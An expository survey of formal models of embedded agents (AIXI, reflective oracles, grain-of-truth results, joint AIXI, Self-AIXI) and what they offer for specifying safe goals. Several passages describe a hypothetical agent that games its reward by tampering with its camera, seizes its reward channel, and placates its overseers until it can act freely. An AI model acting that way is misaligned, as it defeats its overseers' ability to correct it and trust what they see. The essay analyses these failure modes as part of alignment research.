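# Formal models of embedded agents and what they do for specifying safe goals

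## What is an embedded agent, and what would a safe goal for one have to do?

An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it models and acts on. People, robots and programs running on real hardware are all embedded agents. The standard mathematics of rational choice mostly describes a dualistic agent, which stands outside its world, takes in information through one channel and sends actions back through another. The theory of embedded agency is about how prediction, choice and goals change when the agent is inside its world. Much of the work comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers want, because any machine with a goal will have to pursue it from within the world.

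Demski and Garrabrant, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), draw the contrast with two characters in *Embedded Agency* (2019). The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and is uncertain only about which game it is. He never has to think about his own brain, because nothing in the game can affect it.

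Emmy is a robot who is part of the world she is planning over. Her choice is itself a fact about that world, and she will take only one action, so it is unclear what it means to ask how things would have gone had she taken another. She is too small to store a full model of the world. She is made of the same stuff as everything around her, so she can overheat, break, or rewrite herself. Demski and Garrabrant say that agents like Emmy have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and have parts that resemble the parts of the environment.

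*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) gives the idea a computational form. It treats the environment as a computation powerful enough to run any algorithm, and the agent as one of the algorithms the environment runs. This model locates the agent within its environment, but how the agent should choose is much harder to specify. The existing theory for Alexei helps show why.

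### AIXI, a complete theory of the outsider

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as an ideal of general intelligence. It extends a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964.

On each turn $t$, the agent sends an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history $h_{<t}$ is the record of all actions and percepts before turn $t$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each next action after a given history. An environment $\nu$ gives the probability of each next percept after a given history and action.

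The agent doesn't know which environment it faces, so it starts with all of the computable ones, meaning every environment that some program could simulate. Each gets a prior weight of about $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe therefore starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, gives the reason for this bias towards simplicity: long explanations are exponentially more numerous than short ones, so any particular long one should get less. The agent predicts with the weighted mixture of all these environments,

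$$\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\, \nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t),$$

and after each percept it multiplies the weight of every $\nu$ by $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t)/\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t)$. This is Bayes' rule. An environment that predicted the percept better than the mixture did gains weight, and one that ruled the percept out drops to zero.

Choosing an action comes next. With deterministic programs $q$ in the place of environments, the whole agent fits on one line:

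$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[r_k + \cdots + r_m\right] \sum_{q:\, U(q,\, a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The expression is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over every program $q$ that, given the actions $a_1 \ldots a_m$, outputs exactly the percepts $o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m$ on a universal machine $U$ (a computer that can run any program). Each such program contributes $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. Those percepts include the ones AIXI has already received, so a program that gets the past wrong contributes nothing. AIXI learns by excluding these programs, and the formula needs no other learning mechanism. The square brackets contain the total reward from the present turn $k$ to the final turn $m$. The alternating maxima and sums on the left describe how AIXI plans. At each turn,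 it picks the action with the highest weighted total reward, summed over all the percepts it might receive.

For example, suppose one turn remains, the actions are "left" and "right", and only three programs fit the past, with lengths of 3, 5 and 5 bits. Their weights are 4/32, 1/32 and 1/32. If the short program gives a reward of 1 for "right" and 0 for "left", and both long ones do the reverse, then "right" scores 4/32 and "left" scores 2/32. AIXI chooses "right", although "left" gives the higher reward under two of the three programs.

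If the true environment is among those with positive weight, a condition called a grain of truth, the mixture's predictions converge on the truth along the history the agent actually produces. The total prediction error is bounded in proportion to the logarithm of one over the true environment's prior weight, so AIXI learns simple worlds fast. Good prediction doesn't guarantee good action, though. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes the "dogmatic prior" that Jan Leike and Hutter constructed, which puts very high weight on an environment that gives zero reward forever if the agent departs from some fixed policy. As long as that policy does tolerably well, AIXI never departs from it, and so never finds out that departing wouldn't have that result. Even Alexei's theory therefore depends on a sensible prior, which the mathematics doesn't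 supply.

### What the formula assumes

AIXI is not computable, because no program can carry out its sum over all programs. The environments it considers are computable, so none of them can contain AIXI. A scaled-down version has the same problem. Soares imagines a predictor that considers only programs below a certain length that run for at most $t$ steps per turn. Working through all of them takes the predictor more than $t$ steps per turn. Any world that contains the predictor therefore also needs more than $t$ steps per turn, and the predictor assigns that world zero probability. AIXI also fails when the world contains a second AIXI, which no computable environment can include. Reflective oracles, an idealised device for programs that reason about one another, later removed that obstacle in theory.

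The formula also gives the world no way to alter the agent. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI as a "Cartesian dualist" because its actions respond to what it perceives, but nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. In Soares's Heating Up game, an agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take a single prize, or it can crack the box open and take all ten, but working out how to open the box means reversing a hash, which takes a great deal of computation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent runs too hot, so what the agent wins depends on how much computing it did to reach its choice. AIXI's definition of an environment, a function from actions to percepts, can't represent the effect of that heat.

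In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring dropped the separation between agent and environment completely. In their model, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world. To Wyeth and Hutter, this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. I think these judgments are compatible, because a workable theory has to assume little enough to be true of a robot but enough to prove something.

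AIXI receives reward as a number alongside each observation, and this feature of the model matters most for goals. A utility function instead assigns a number to how things actually turn out, whether or not the agent observes it. Soares gives the example of an agent that earns reward when its camera shows smiling human faces. A sufficiently capable agent would do well to put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the lens and guard it. Punishing such attempts may stop them for a while, but Soares argues that it also gives the agent a reason to placate its overseers until it can take the reward channel for good. Researchers call this kind of outcome wireheading. The argument concerns an ideal maximiser of a signal, and how far it applies to trained systems is a separate question.

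Moving from rewards to utilities creates its own problem. Soares uses the example of making diamond, which is about as objective as a goal can be. The score is the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. But AIXI represents the world as a program together with a list of inputs and outputs. No part of that program is labeled "carbon", so the score is undefined until someone specifies which part counts as an atom.

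### The claim that safe goals need a theory of agents

Demski and Garrabrant sort the open problems into four areas. Decision theory concerns how an agent can compare actions when it could work out in advance which one it will choose, and when the world may contain copies of it. Embedded world-models covers how to reason about a world too large to represent, including mathematical facts the agent hasn't had time to compute. Robust delegation is about how an agent can hand its goal to a more intelligent successor or later self, and how humans can hand theirs to a more intelligent machine. Subsystem alignment is about keeping an agent's parts from working against the whole, which could happen if a powerful search process produced another optimiser with aims of its own. They warn against treating these as separate problems, since each overlaps with the others.

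Their survey largely reworks an earlier research programme that Soares and Fallenstein set out for MIRI in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* introduced it in December 2014 under a different title. In its strongest form, the position is that people cannot reliably specify a goal for a kind of agent they cannot describe.

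Soares and Fallenstein argue that testing alone cannot justify confidence in a system more capable than its designers. They cite a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to try to produce an oscillator. The search turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A system more capable than its designers will find stranger solutions than that, in situations that no test covered, so confidence in it must rest on understanding. Soares and Fallenstein divide this understanding into knowing exactly what problem the system is meant to solve and knowing why this particular system solves it. The second has to wait until the system exists, but work on the first can begin now. For an agent inside its world, there is no agreed way to specify which worlds are possible, which actions count as available, or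 how to score the result.

Soares and Fallenstein use chess as their model of success. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no mere machine could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of moves and replies. Nobody can build the full tree, but it defines what a practical chess heuristic approximates. Soares and Fallenstein want an equivalent ideal for general intelligence. Chess is a single favourable case, and they grant that in many other fields the application came before the theory.

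According to the agenda, people might reach superintelligence (an intellect beyond the best human brains in practically every field) with heuristics they barely understand, but it is unlikely that anyone could then align such a system with human interests. A very capable system built without the theory would therefore be a counterexample to the claim only if people also had good grounds to trust its goal.

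Demski and Garrabrant make a weaker claim than the agenda's, and it is easier to accept. The basic concepts of agency seem wrong to them because they fit embedded agents so badly, and they worry that developers who still rely on those concepts while building powerful optimisers would be in a bad position. They don't expect a future AI to fail because it is "bad at counterfactuals", and they mostly don't link a research problem directly to a particular accident. They present the work as an intellectual puzzle and leave aside the long argument over whether AI needs these insights at all.

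### Four requirements for a safe goal

Soares and Fallenstein name three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it receives, specifying beneficial goals formally, and making sure that the agent helps its programmers to fix the mistakes they will inevitably make. They add that understanding a goal is different from having it. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway. A machine could likewise work out exactly what its designers meant and remain unmoved, unless they had deliberately built it to care. Goal specification, in the sense of fixing what a system pursues so that its pursuit is what its designers want, then comes to four requirements:

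- People must be able to state the goal formally, so that it ranks the ways the world might go.
- The goal must refer to the right things in the world, such as diamonds or people, rather than to sensor readings that usually accompany them.
- The goal must persist while the agent learns, changes itself and builds successors, and it must still leave people able to correct the agent.
- People must have a way to put the goal into a real system, so that the system actually pursues it.

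A formal result can help with one of these and not the rest. For example, AIXI's goal is fully formalized as the sum of future rewards. But those rewards are part of AIXI's own input, which reflects what the designers want only as long as nobody tampers with the input channel. The goal persists by assumption, because nothing in the formalism can change the agent. For the same reason, the formalism doesn't describe how the agent could be corrected. AIXI can't be implemented exactly because it is uncomputable, but researchers have built working approximations.

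Meulemans and colleagues replace AIXI's environments with "universes" that contain both the agent and its surroundings, so the agent must predict its own actions as well as its percepts. The reward is still a number inside the percept, so moving the agent inside the world doesn't automatically make its goal safer.

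## Can agents form correct beliefs about agents that are modelling them?

An embedded agent usually shares its world with other agents, some of which will try to predict what it does. AIXI can't represent even one other agent as powerful as itself, and more computing power alone doesn't solve the problem. Each agent's best action depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects, and so on without end.

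In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, suppose that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and access to each other's source code. If player 1 is going to show heads, player 2 can work this out and show tails. But player 1 can work that out too, and will show tails instead. Whatever they choose, the loser would have won by switching, so the programs can't both predict correctly and act on their predictions. If they try to predict by running each other's code, player 1 simulates player 2 simulating player 1, and so on, and neither program finishes. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will finish, doesn't help, because the opponent now has a halting oracle too and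 is no longer an ordinary program.

Game theory avoids the contradiction by letting players randomise. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player would do better by changing only their own. The only equilibrium of matching pennies is for both players to show heads with probability one half. The equilibrium identifies a consistent set of beliefs, but it doesn't explain how the players would come to hold them. Game theory also starts from a list of the players, which a robot isn't given. The other agents a robot meets are physical objects like everything else in its environment.

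### Learning from repeated play

Players who meet repeatedly can learn about one another from experience. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows their own payoffs and sees every past move, but doesn't know the others' strategies. A strategy gives the probability of each next move after any possible history. Each player starts with a prior over the strategies the others might be using, updates it by Bayes' rule, and follows the plan with the highest expected payoff, counting later rounds for less.

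Kalai and Lehrer proved that these players approach equilibrium if their priors contain a grain of truth, meaning that each prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others are really using. For any small number $\varepsilon$, play from some point on closely resembles an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching strategies. The players don't have to assume that the others are rational. Their forecasts of the game become accurate for the same reason that AIXI's do in a computable world, so each player is eventually choosing a best response to nearly correct beliefs, which is almost the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

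Priors that meet the condition are hard to find, but some small examples exist. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. Suppose the players repeat this game, and each believes that the other is using a "grim trigger" strategy. A player using such a strategy cooperates until some fixed round (or forever) and then defects for good, but also defects for good as soon as the other player defects. Given these beliefs, a player sees no point in cooperating once anyone has defected. While both are still cooperating, the best plan is to continue until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect first. This plan is itself a grim trigger strategy, so both players have a grain of truth. They end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

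Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that this example fails once tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, is added to the set of strategies. Suppose a patient player defects, expecting the other to do the same, and the other cooperates. Under the old beliefs, the player could not restore cooperation. Now the other player might be using tit-for-tat, so it may be worth cooperating again to find out. But a plan to defect first and then try cooperating is neither a grim trigger nor tit-for-tat, so the player's best response is outside the set of strategies that the opponent thinks possible. Adding this plan to the set gives both players something new to respond to, and the best response can again fall outside the set.

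A very large set of strategies doesn't work either. There are uncountably many strategies, and no prior can give positive probability to each of them. The computable strategies are countable, but the best response to a mixture of all of them is generally not computable. Leike and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers, which is a problem when its environment includes equally powerful agents. If the players instead started out certain of one particular equilibrium, their beliefs would be correct, but they would have nothing to learn. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

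### Why economists doubted that it could be done

Nachbar showed that the failure is common in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997). In many repeated games, if the players' beliefs are diverse in a sense he calls neutrality, each player chooses a strategy that the opponent was certain would not be played. He generalised the result in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003), showing that for a large class of games, no beliefs can be learnable, consistent and sufficiently diverse at once.

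Reasonable beliefs can exclude the truth, even in a simple game like matching pennies. Suppose each player thinks the other is tossing a biased coin and tries to learn the bias. If a player's estimate differs at all from one half, the best response is to show one particular side for certain. So the history of play determines both players' moves, while each still believes the other is tossing a coin. Evidence cannot correct this belief, because neither player's prior includes the opponent's actual strategy.

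Norman (2022) argues in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that players need to be able to learn only the strategies in the set that are optimal to play, not all of them. This weaker requirement is consistent in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games, where players gain by matching each other.

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved an impossibility result that places no restrictions on the players' priors or how they learn. In their version of matching pennies, players A and B play for an ice cream cone, a milk shake, a coke and a bag of chips, and neither knows how much the other likes each prize. Nature draws these tastes once, from a continuous range, before play begins. Suppose the history so far leads B to give A a 12.7% chance of showing heads. A rational player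 randomises only when exactly indifferent, so B will randomise only if

$$0.127\,u_B(\text{buy cone}) + 0.873\,u_B(\text{eat chips}) = 0.127\,u_B(\text{drink coke}) + 0.873\,u_B(\text{buy shake}).$$

At any point in the game, only finitely many histories are possible, so B can hold only finitely many different forecasts. The probability that randomly drawn tastes satisfy any of these equations exactly is therefore zero. So both players choose definite moves, which means that in matching pennies they can't both have predicted correctly.

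This version of the argument, which goes back to James Jordan, covers players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young extended it to players who plan ahead. If such players learned to predict each other, their forecasts would be nearly right for any desired number of rounds in a row. Each player can get roughly zero on average by tossing a fair coin, and the game is nearly zero-sum, so both must expect roughly zero. But a player facing a predictable opponent would expect to do better than that, so both must be randomising in each of those rounds, which means that both are exactly indifferent between their actions. Foster and Young show that this requires a coincidence among the payoffs that has probability zero. With probability one, then, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles near a Nash equilibrium.

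Their theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which players randomise over all their actions in every equilibrium, after the payoffs are changed by small random amounts. If these changes are normally distributed, failure has a positive probability in any finite game. The long-run frequencies of heads and tails may look like an equilibrium to an outside observer even though the players are predicting badly.

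### An oracle for programs that consult it

The way around these results came from computability theory. Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. Let $T$ be a program that can toss coins and call the oracle $O$, and let $p$ be a rational number between 0 and 1. The query $(T, p)$ asks whether $T$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. The oracle answers 1 for yes or 0 for no, and it may choose its answer at random, independently on each call. It is reflective if, for every $T$ and $p$,

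$$\mathbb{P}(T^O = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,p) = 1 \text{ with certainty},$$

$$\mathbb{P}(T^O = 0) > 1 - p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,p) = 0 \text{ with certainty}.$$

Here $T^O$ is the output of $T$ when it runs with the oracle. If $T$ always halts with a 0 or a 1, the second line applies exactly when $T$ outputs 1 with probability less than $p$. The oracle must therefore answer correctly unless that probability is exactly $p$, in which case it may give either answer or randomise. If $T$ might run forever, the oracle also has some freedom in how it assigns the probability of not halting to the outputs 0 and 1.

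This freedom is enough to avoid the liar paradox. Suppose a program $L$ uses a standard trick to obtain its own source code, queries the oracle about whether $L$ outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability $q$, then $L$ outputs 1 with probability $1-q$.

- If $q < 1/2$, then $L$ outputs 1 more than half the time, so the oracle must always answer 1. That makes $q = 1$, a contradiction.
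- If $q > 1/2$, then $L$ outputs 1 less than half the time, so the oracle must always answer 0. That makes $q = 0$, again a contradiction.

That leaves only $q = 1/2$. The oracle then answers at random, $L$ outputs 1 exactly half the time, and both conditions hold. Every reflective oracle must treat this program the same way.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. Let $W(a)$ be a program that simulates the world with the agent's action set to $a$, and let $u$ score the outcome between 0 and 1. Now define a program $E$ that outputs 1 with probability

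$$\frac{u(W(1)) - u(W(0)) + 1}{2}.$$

The probability that $E$ outputs 1, averaged over everything random in the world, is above one half exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent therefore queries $(E, 1/2)$ and takes the action the oracle returns. For instance, if action 0 leads to an outcome worth 1 and action 1 to an outcome worth 0.75, then $E$ outputs 1 with probability 0.375, and the agent takes action 0. The simulated world may contain other agents that choose in the same way. This causes no infinite regress because the agent only queries the oracle about the simulation and never runs it.

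Matching pennies now has a consistent solution. Heads is action 1, and the two players show heads with probabilities $s_1$ and $s_2$. With a payoff of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, player 1's version of $E$ outputs 1 with probability $s_2$, and player 2's outputs 1 with probability $1 - s_1$. If $s_2$ were above one half, the oracle's output would make player 1 always show heads. Player 2 would then always show tails, so $s_2$ would be 0, contradicting the assumption. Similar reasoning rules out everything except $s_1 = s_2 = 1/2$, which is the Nash equilibrium.

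Fallenstein and colleagues prove that in any game with finitely many players and actions, players who choose this way are in a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers their queries reflectively. The random choices in the equilibrium come from the oracle, and each player treats the others as an ordinary part of the world.

### Why such an oracle exists

In the existence proof, Fallenstein and colleagues look for a fixed point of a rule that revises two infinite tables. One table gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query, and the other gives the probability that each program outputs 1. The rule is needed because most pairs of tables are inconsistent. For a query $(T,p)$, the new answer is 1 if the old probability that $T$ outputs 1 is above $p$, and 0 if it is below $p$. If the two are equal, the rule allows any probability of answering 1. For a program, the rule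 carries out one step of the computation. A program that tosses a fair coin gets the average of the old entries for its two possible next states. A program that calls the oracle gets a similar average, weighted by the oracle's old entry for that query.

If a pair of tables can remain unchanged under this rule, the oracle's answers match what the programs do, and the oracle is reflective. A theorem of Kakutani, which Ky Fan extended to infinitely many dimensions, guarantees that such a pair exists under two conditions. The space of possible tables must be compact and convex, which it is because every entry lies between 0 and 1. The permitted revisions of any pair must also form a nonempty, closed and convex set, and they must not jump as the tables change gradually. Letting the oracle randomise at the threshold makes this possible. If it had to give a definite answer there, its answers would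 jump from 0 to 1, and the liar program would have no consistent entry.

This proof doesn't show how to find the oracle. Leike and colleagues later gave a procedure that finds one in the limit. It lists all possible queries and builds increasingly precise tables of answers. The table at stage $k$ covers the first $k$ queries, with probabilities rounded to multiples of $2^{-k}$. To check it, the procedure runs the programs in those queries for $k$ steps each, which takes a finite time. It then looks for a finer table that passes the next check and stays close to the present one, and backtracks if there is none. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the procedure backtracks to each stage only finitely often. The tables eventually settle on a sequence that converges to a reflective oracle.

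A function that some procedure approximates in this way is called limit-computable. The procedure's guesses converge to the right answer, but there is no general way to tell how close the current guess is. Limit-computability is weaker than computability, and no program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. Reflective oracles can't solve the halting problem. If they could, a program could work out what the limit-computable oracle would answer about it and then do the opposite with certainty.

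### Solving the grain of truth problem

*Reflective Oracles* dealt with games that the players play once and already understand. Leike and colleagues studied agents that learn over an unlimited number of turns. They considered every environment that a program with access to one fixed reflective oracle can generate. Some of these programs may never produce an output, but the oracle fills the resulting gaps in their predictions consistently. Unlike the set of computable environments, this set contains a Bayesian mixture of all its members, and a program with access to the oracle can carry out the best policy for that mixture. So the possibilities that each agent considers include an environment that contains other Bayesian agents of equal power.

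Leike and colleagues also said that, by Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, Bayesian agents would converge to equilibrium in known repeated games. They didn't prove that the theorem's conditions hold, but Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) do so in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. Kalai and Lehrer's players have beliefs about one another's strategies, so the proof needs a set of strategies as well as a set of environments. It also needs a belief about an opponent that gives positive weight to every strategy in the set and can be computed with the oracle.

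A natural choice for a player's belief about the others is a weighted average of all the strategies, but the usual weights, which favour short programs, can only be approximated from below and don't add up to one. Wyeth and colleagues get around this with a program that has access to its own description. It queries the oracle for the probability it has assigned to the moves so far, and uses the result to compute probabilities for the next move. They prove that Bayesian players with this belief come to play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium in any computable repeated game. They also correct the 2016 paper by noting that the players don't need to know that the others are Bayesian.

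These players end up randomising. A Bayesian always has a deterministic plan that is at least as good, but that plan may lie outside the set. When a player uses the oracle to compare two equally good actions, it gets a random answer and acts on it. In matching pennies, players who care little about future rounds end up showing each side about half the time.

The earlier impossibility theorems remain true, but their assumptions don't all hold here. According to Wyeth and colleagues, Nachbar's argument requires that for every randomising strategy in the set, there is a deterministic one whose every move has at least some minimum probability under the randomising strategy. The set of oracle strategies doesn't meet this condition. One strategy in it queries the oracle in round $t$ about what the $t$-th program on a list of all programs is likely to do, then does the opposite. Every deterministic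 strategy in the set appears somewhere on the list, so each differs from this strategy in at least one round.

Foster and Young's argument fails for a different reason. They draw payoffs from a continuous range, and such a draw has probability zero of producing the payoffs of a computable game, because there are only countably many computable payoffs. Their players fail because exact indifference between actions is infinitely unlikely, but the oracle can also influence players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. This is a legitimate but delicate way to escape the theorem.

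### When the players don't know the game

A grain of truth does not guarantee that players reach an equilibrium if they also have to learn the rules. Leike and colleagues show this with two Bayesian agents that don't know they are playing matching pennies. One repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, and the other always shows heads, so one wins two thirds of the rounds and the other wins one third. Either could win more by changing its policy, but each has a dogmatic prior like the one that can trap AIXI in a fixed policy, so neither tries anything else and they never reach an equilibrium.

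Thompson sampling, a method William Thompson proposed in 1933, makes agents explore. The agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were the real one. It continues for long enough to cover most of the future reward it cares about, then updates its beliefs and draws again. Even an environment the agent considers unlikely may be drawn, so a dogmatic prior can't keep the agent in one pattern forever. Leike and colleagues prove that if every agent uses Thompson sampling over the oracle environments, the probability that each agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response tends to one. This holds for any computable game, including games that don't repeat. The agents don't need to know the rules, how many other agents there are, or even that there are any.

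This guarantee has two weaknesses. The agents never learn what would have happened in situations they didn't reach, so they may respond badly if something unexpected takes them there. The more serious weakness is the standard of success, asymptotic optimality, which compares the agent's expected reward with the best reward still available after the history it has actually produced. An agent that explores its way into a disaster that leaves only zero reward therefore counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from then on. A Bayesian agent that is reluctant to explore may miss good options but may also avoid such disasters, and the theorem doesn't remove this trade-off.

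### One oracle for everyone, and what it selects

All of these results assume that every agent consults the same oracle. This assumption matters because many games have several equilibria. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, there is a reflective oracle that makes the players choose it. The oracle therefore determines which equilibrium the agents play, as well as letting them predict one another. For example, if two drivers must each pick a side of the road, one reflective oracle puts both on the left and another puts both on the right. If each driver consults a different one of these oracles, they crash because each wrongly predicts the other's choice, even though each has a consistent view of the world.

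Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify. They speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture, or for parts of a single mind. The assumption is more natural when an agent predicts its own future actions, because only that agent has to consult the oracle.

The computation required is also far beyond what is practical. Ten queries with probabilities in multiples of $2^{-10}$ allow about $10^{30}$ different tables, and a useful oracle would have to cover vastly more queries. Leike and colleagues call their solution purely theoretical, though they think its limit-computability suggests that practical methods could follow. But limit-computability guarantees only eventual convergence, at an unknown rate, so any particular approximation may be poor. The theory does have a conceptual use. Fallenstein and colleagues suggest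 that studying ideal reasoners inside their world could show which difficulties come from limited computing power and which come from being part of the world.

Even when agents converge to an equilibrium, they may all be worse off than they could have been. When two of these agents play the prisoner's dilemma once, each compares its actions while holding the other's action fixed. Defection scores higher whatever the other does, so the oracle's answers lead both to defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. Repeating the game allows cooperation but doesn't ensure it, as the grim trigger players show. Agents that base their choices on each other's code can sometimes do better, but they need a different decision rule.

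### What correct beliefs do for a safe goal

Reflective oracles help most clearly with stating goals formally. A goal that ranks possible futures can guide an agent only if the agent has expectations about which future will occur. Reflective oracles give an ideal agent consistent expectations about a world containing other ideal agents, which it previously lacked. We can therefore define what it means to maximise a given quantity in a world full of people and machines that anticipate the maximiser.

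The results help much less with making the goal refer to the right things. In *Reflective Oracles*, the utility function is a table that assigns a number to each outcome, so the agent's score depends on what happens in the world. But the world program has to return an outcome listed in the table, such as "the agent receives $20". To write that program, the designers must already know which parts of the world count as the things they care about. In the later work on learning, the goal is again a reward inside the agent's percept, so an agent that seizes its reward channel and keeps the reward at its maximum is playing a best response by the standard of these theorems.

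The goal persists only by assumption, as it does in AIXI. The environment may now contain other agents of equal power, but none of them can rewrite this agent's policy. Accurate prediction also does not make an agent easier to correct. A machine's overseers are among the agents it models, and they are trying to model it too. Better beliefs about them would help a machine with a good goal to understand what they want, but would equally help a machine with a bad goal to work out what they expect to see and placate them, as Soares feared. An equilibrium between the machine and its overseers guarantees only that neither side could do much better for itself by changing its own behaviour.

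These results assume an agent that already maximises whatever reward or utility its designers specify, and they provide no method for building one.

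## What changes when an agent predicts its own actions too?

A reflective oracle lets an agent model others as powerful as itself, but the agent still assigns probabilities only to its percepts and leaves its own actions out of its model of the world. The people and machines around it may be predicting those actions. If some of the machines run the same software as the agent, its decision is evidence about theirs. To use that evidence, the agent has to predict its own actions too.

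### Putting actions and percepts under one distribution

The most direct approach applies Solomonoff's universal distribution, which can predict any sequence of symbols, to the whole record of actions and percepts. Researchers usually assumed this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter could find no solid proof that it would, so they analysed the resulting agent, which they call joint AIXI.

Let $\nu_i$ be a hypothesis about what produces the record, $w_i$ its prior weight, and $\xi_U$ the weighted sum of all the hypotheses. When joint AIXI considers an action $a_t$ after the history $h_{<t}$, it gives each hypothesis the weight

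$$w_i(h_{<t}a_t) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi_U(h_{<t}a_t)}.$$

AIXI weights each environment only by how well it predicted the percepts. In joint AIXI, a hypothesis also gains weight by predicting the actions, including the one under consideration. Suppose two equally weighted hypotheses give "left" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. When the agent forecasts what it will see if it goes left, it gives the first hypothesis nine times as much weight as the second. When it considers going right, the ratio is reversed.

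This weighting makes learning harder to guarantee. Joint AIXI's planning is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of them describes how its actions are generated. Wyeth and Hutter therefore allow any sequence of actions and study the worst case. In their simple test environment, the agent picks 0 or 1 and receives its choice back as a reward. Using a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, they prove that for some action sequences, the probability joint AIXI gives to the whole run of copied rewards tends to zero as the run grows. AIXI's probability for the same run never falls below a fixed positive number, because the copying rule is one of its hypotheses.

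This happens because actions affect the weights. Wyeth and Hutter also define a mixture of the same hypotheses that updates its weights only on percepts. They show that this mixture never does worse than AIXI's by more than a constant factor.

A small correction to joint AIXI recovers part of what it lost. Some programs in the mixture stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to less than one. Dividing each probability by their sum makes them add up to one. With this correction, joint AIXI learns any deterministic environment in AIXI's class, meaning that its probability for the correct next percept tends to one whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

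The negative result is also limited, because the action sequences that cause the failure are uncomputable and an adversary would have to pick them. In the copying environment, the best policy is to choose 1 every time, so the record is very predictable. Joint AIXI may never generate a harmful sequence, so nobody knows whether it would behave well in ordinary environments.

### Self-AIXI

In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed an agent that uses predictions of its own behaviour to save itself planning. Self-AIXI has a mixture $\xi$ over environments and a separate mixture $\zeta$ over the policies it might be following. AIXI searches through all its possible future actions, but Self-AIXI looks only one step ahead. It scores each available action by assuming that it will afterwards behave as $\zeta$ predicts, and takes the best:

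$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a Q_{\xi^\zeta}(h,a).$$

Here $Q$ is the expected reward, with later rewards discounted. Meulemans and colleagues explain how such a short-sighted rule could approach full planning. At first, the agent's choices are one step better than the behaviour it predicts for itself. These choices enter the history, and $\zeta$ learns to predict them. The agent then looks one step beyond behaviour that already looks one step ahead, so it effectively looks two steps ahead, and this horizon keeps growing as the process repeats.

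Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI under certain conditions. One is that the policies it considers must include the one it follows, which is called a "grain of truth" about itself. They didn't show how to satisfy this condition, but reflective oracles can. Also, any reward the agent loses by acting as it predicts instead of optimally must not become much larger after an arbitrary action than after one it would expect of itself. Catt and colleagues conjectured that this limit on the loss holds for all reasonable sets of hypotheses, with a few exotic exceptions.

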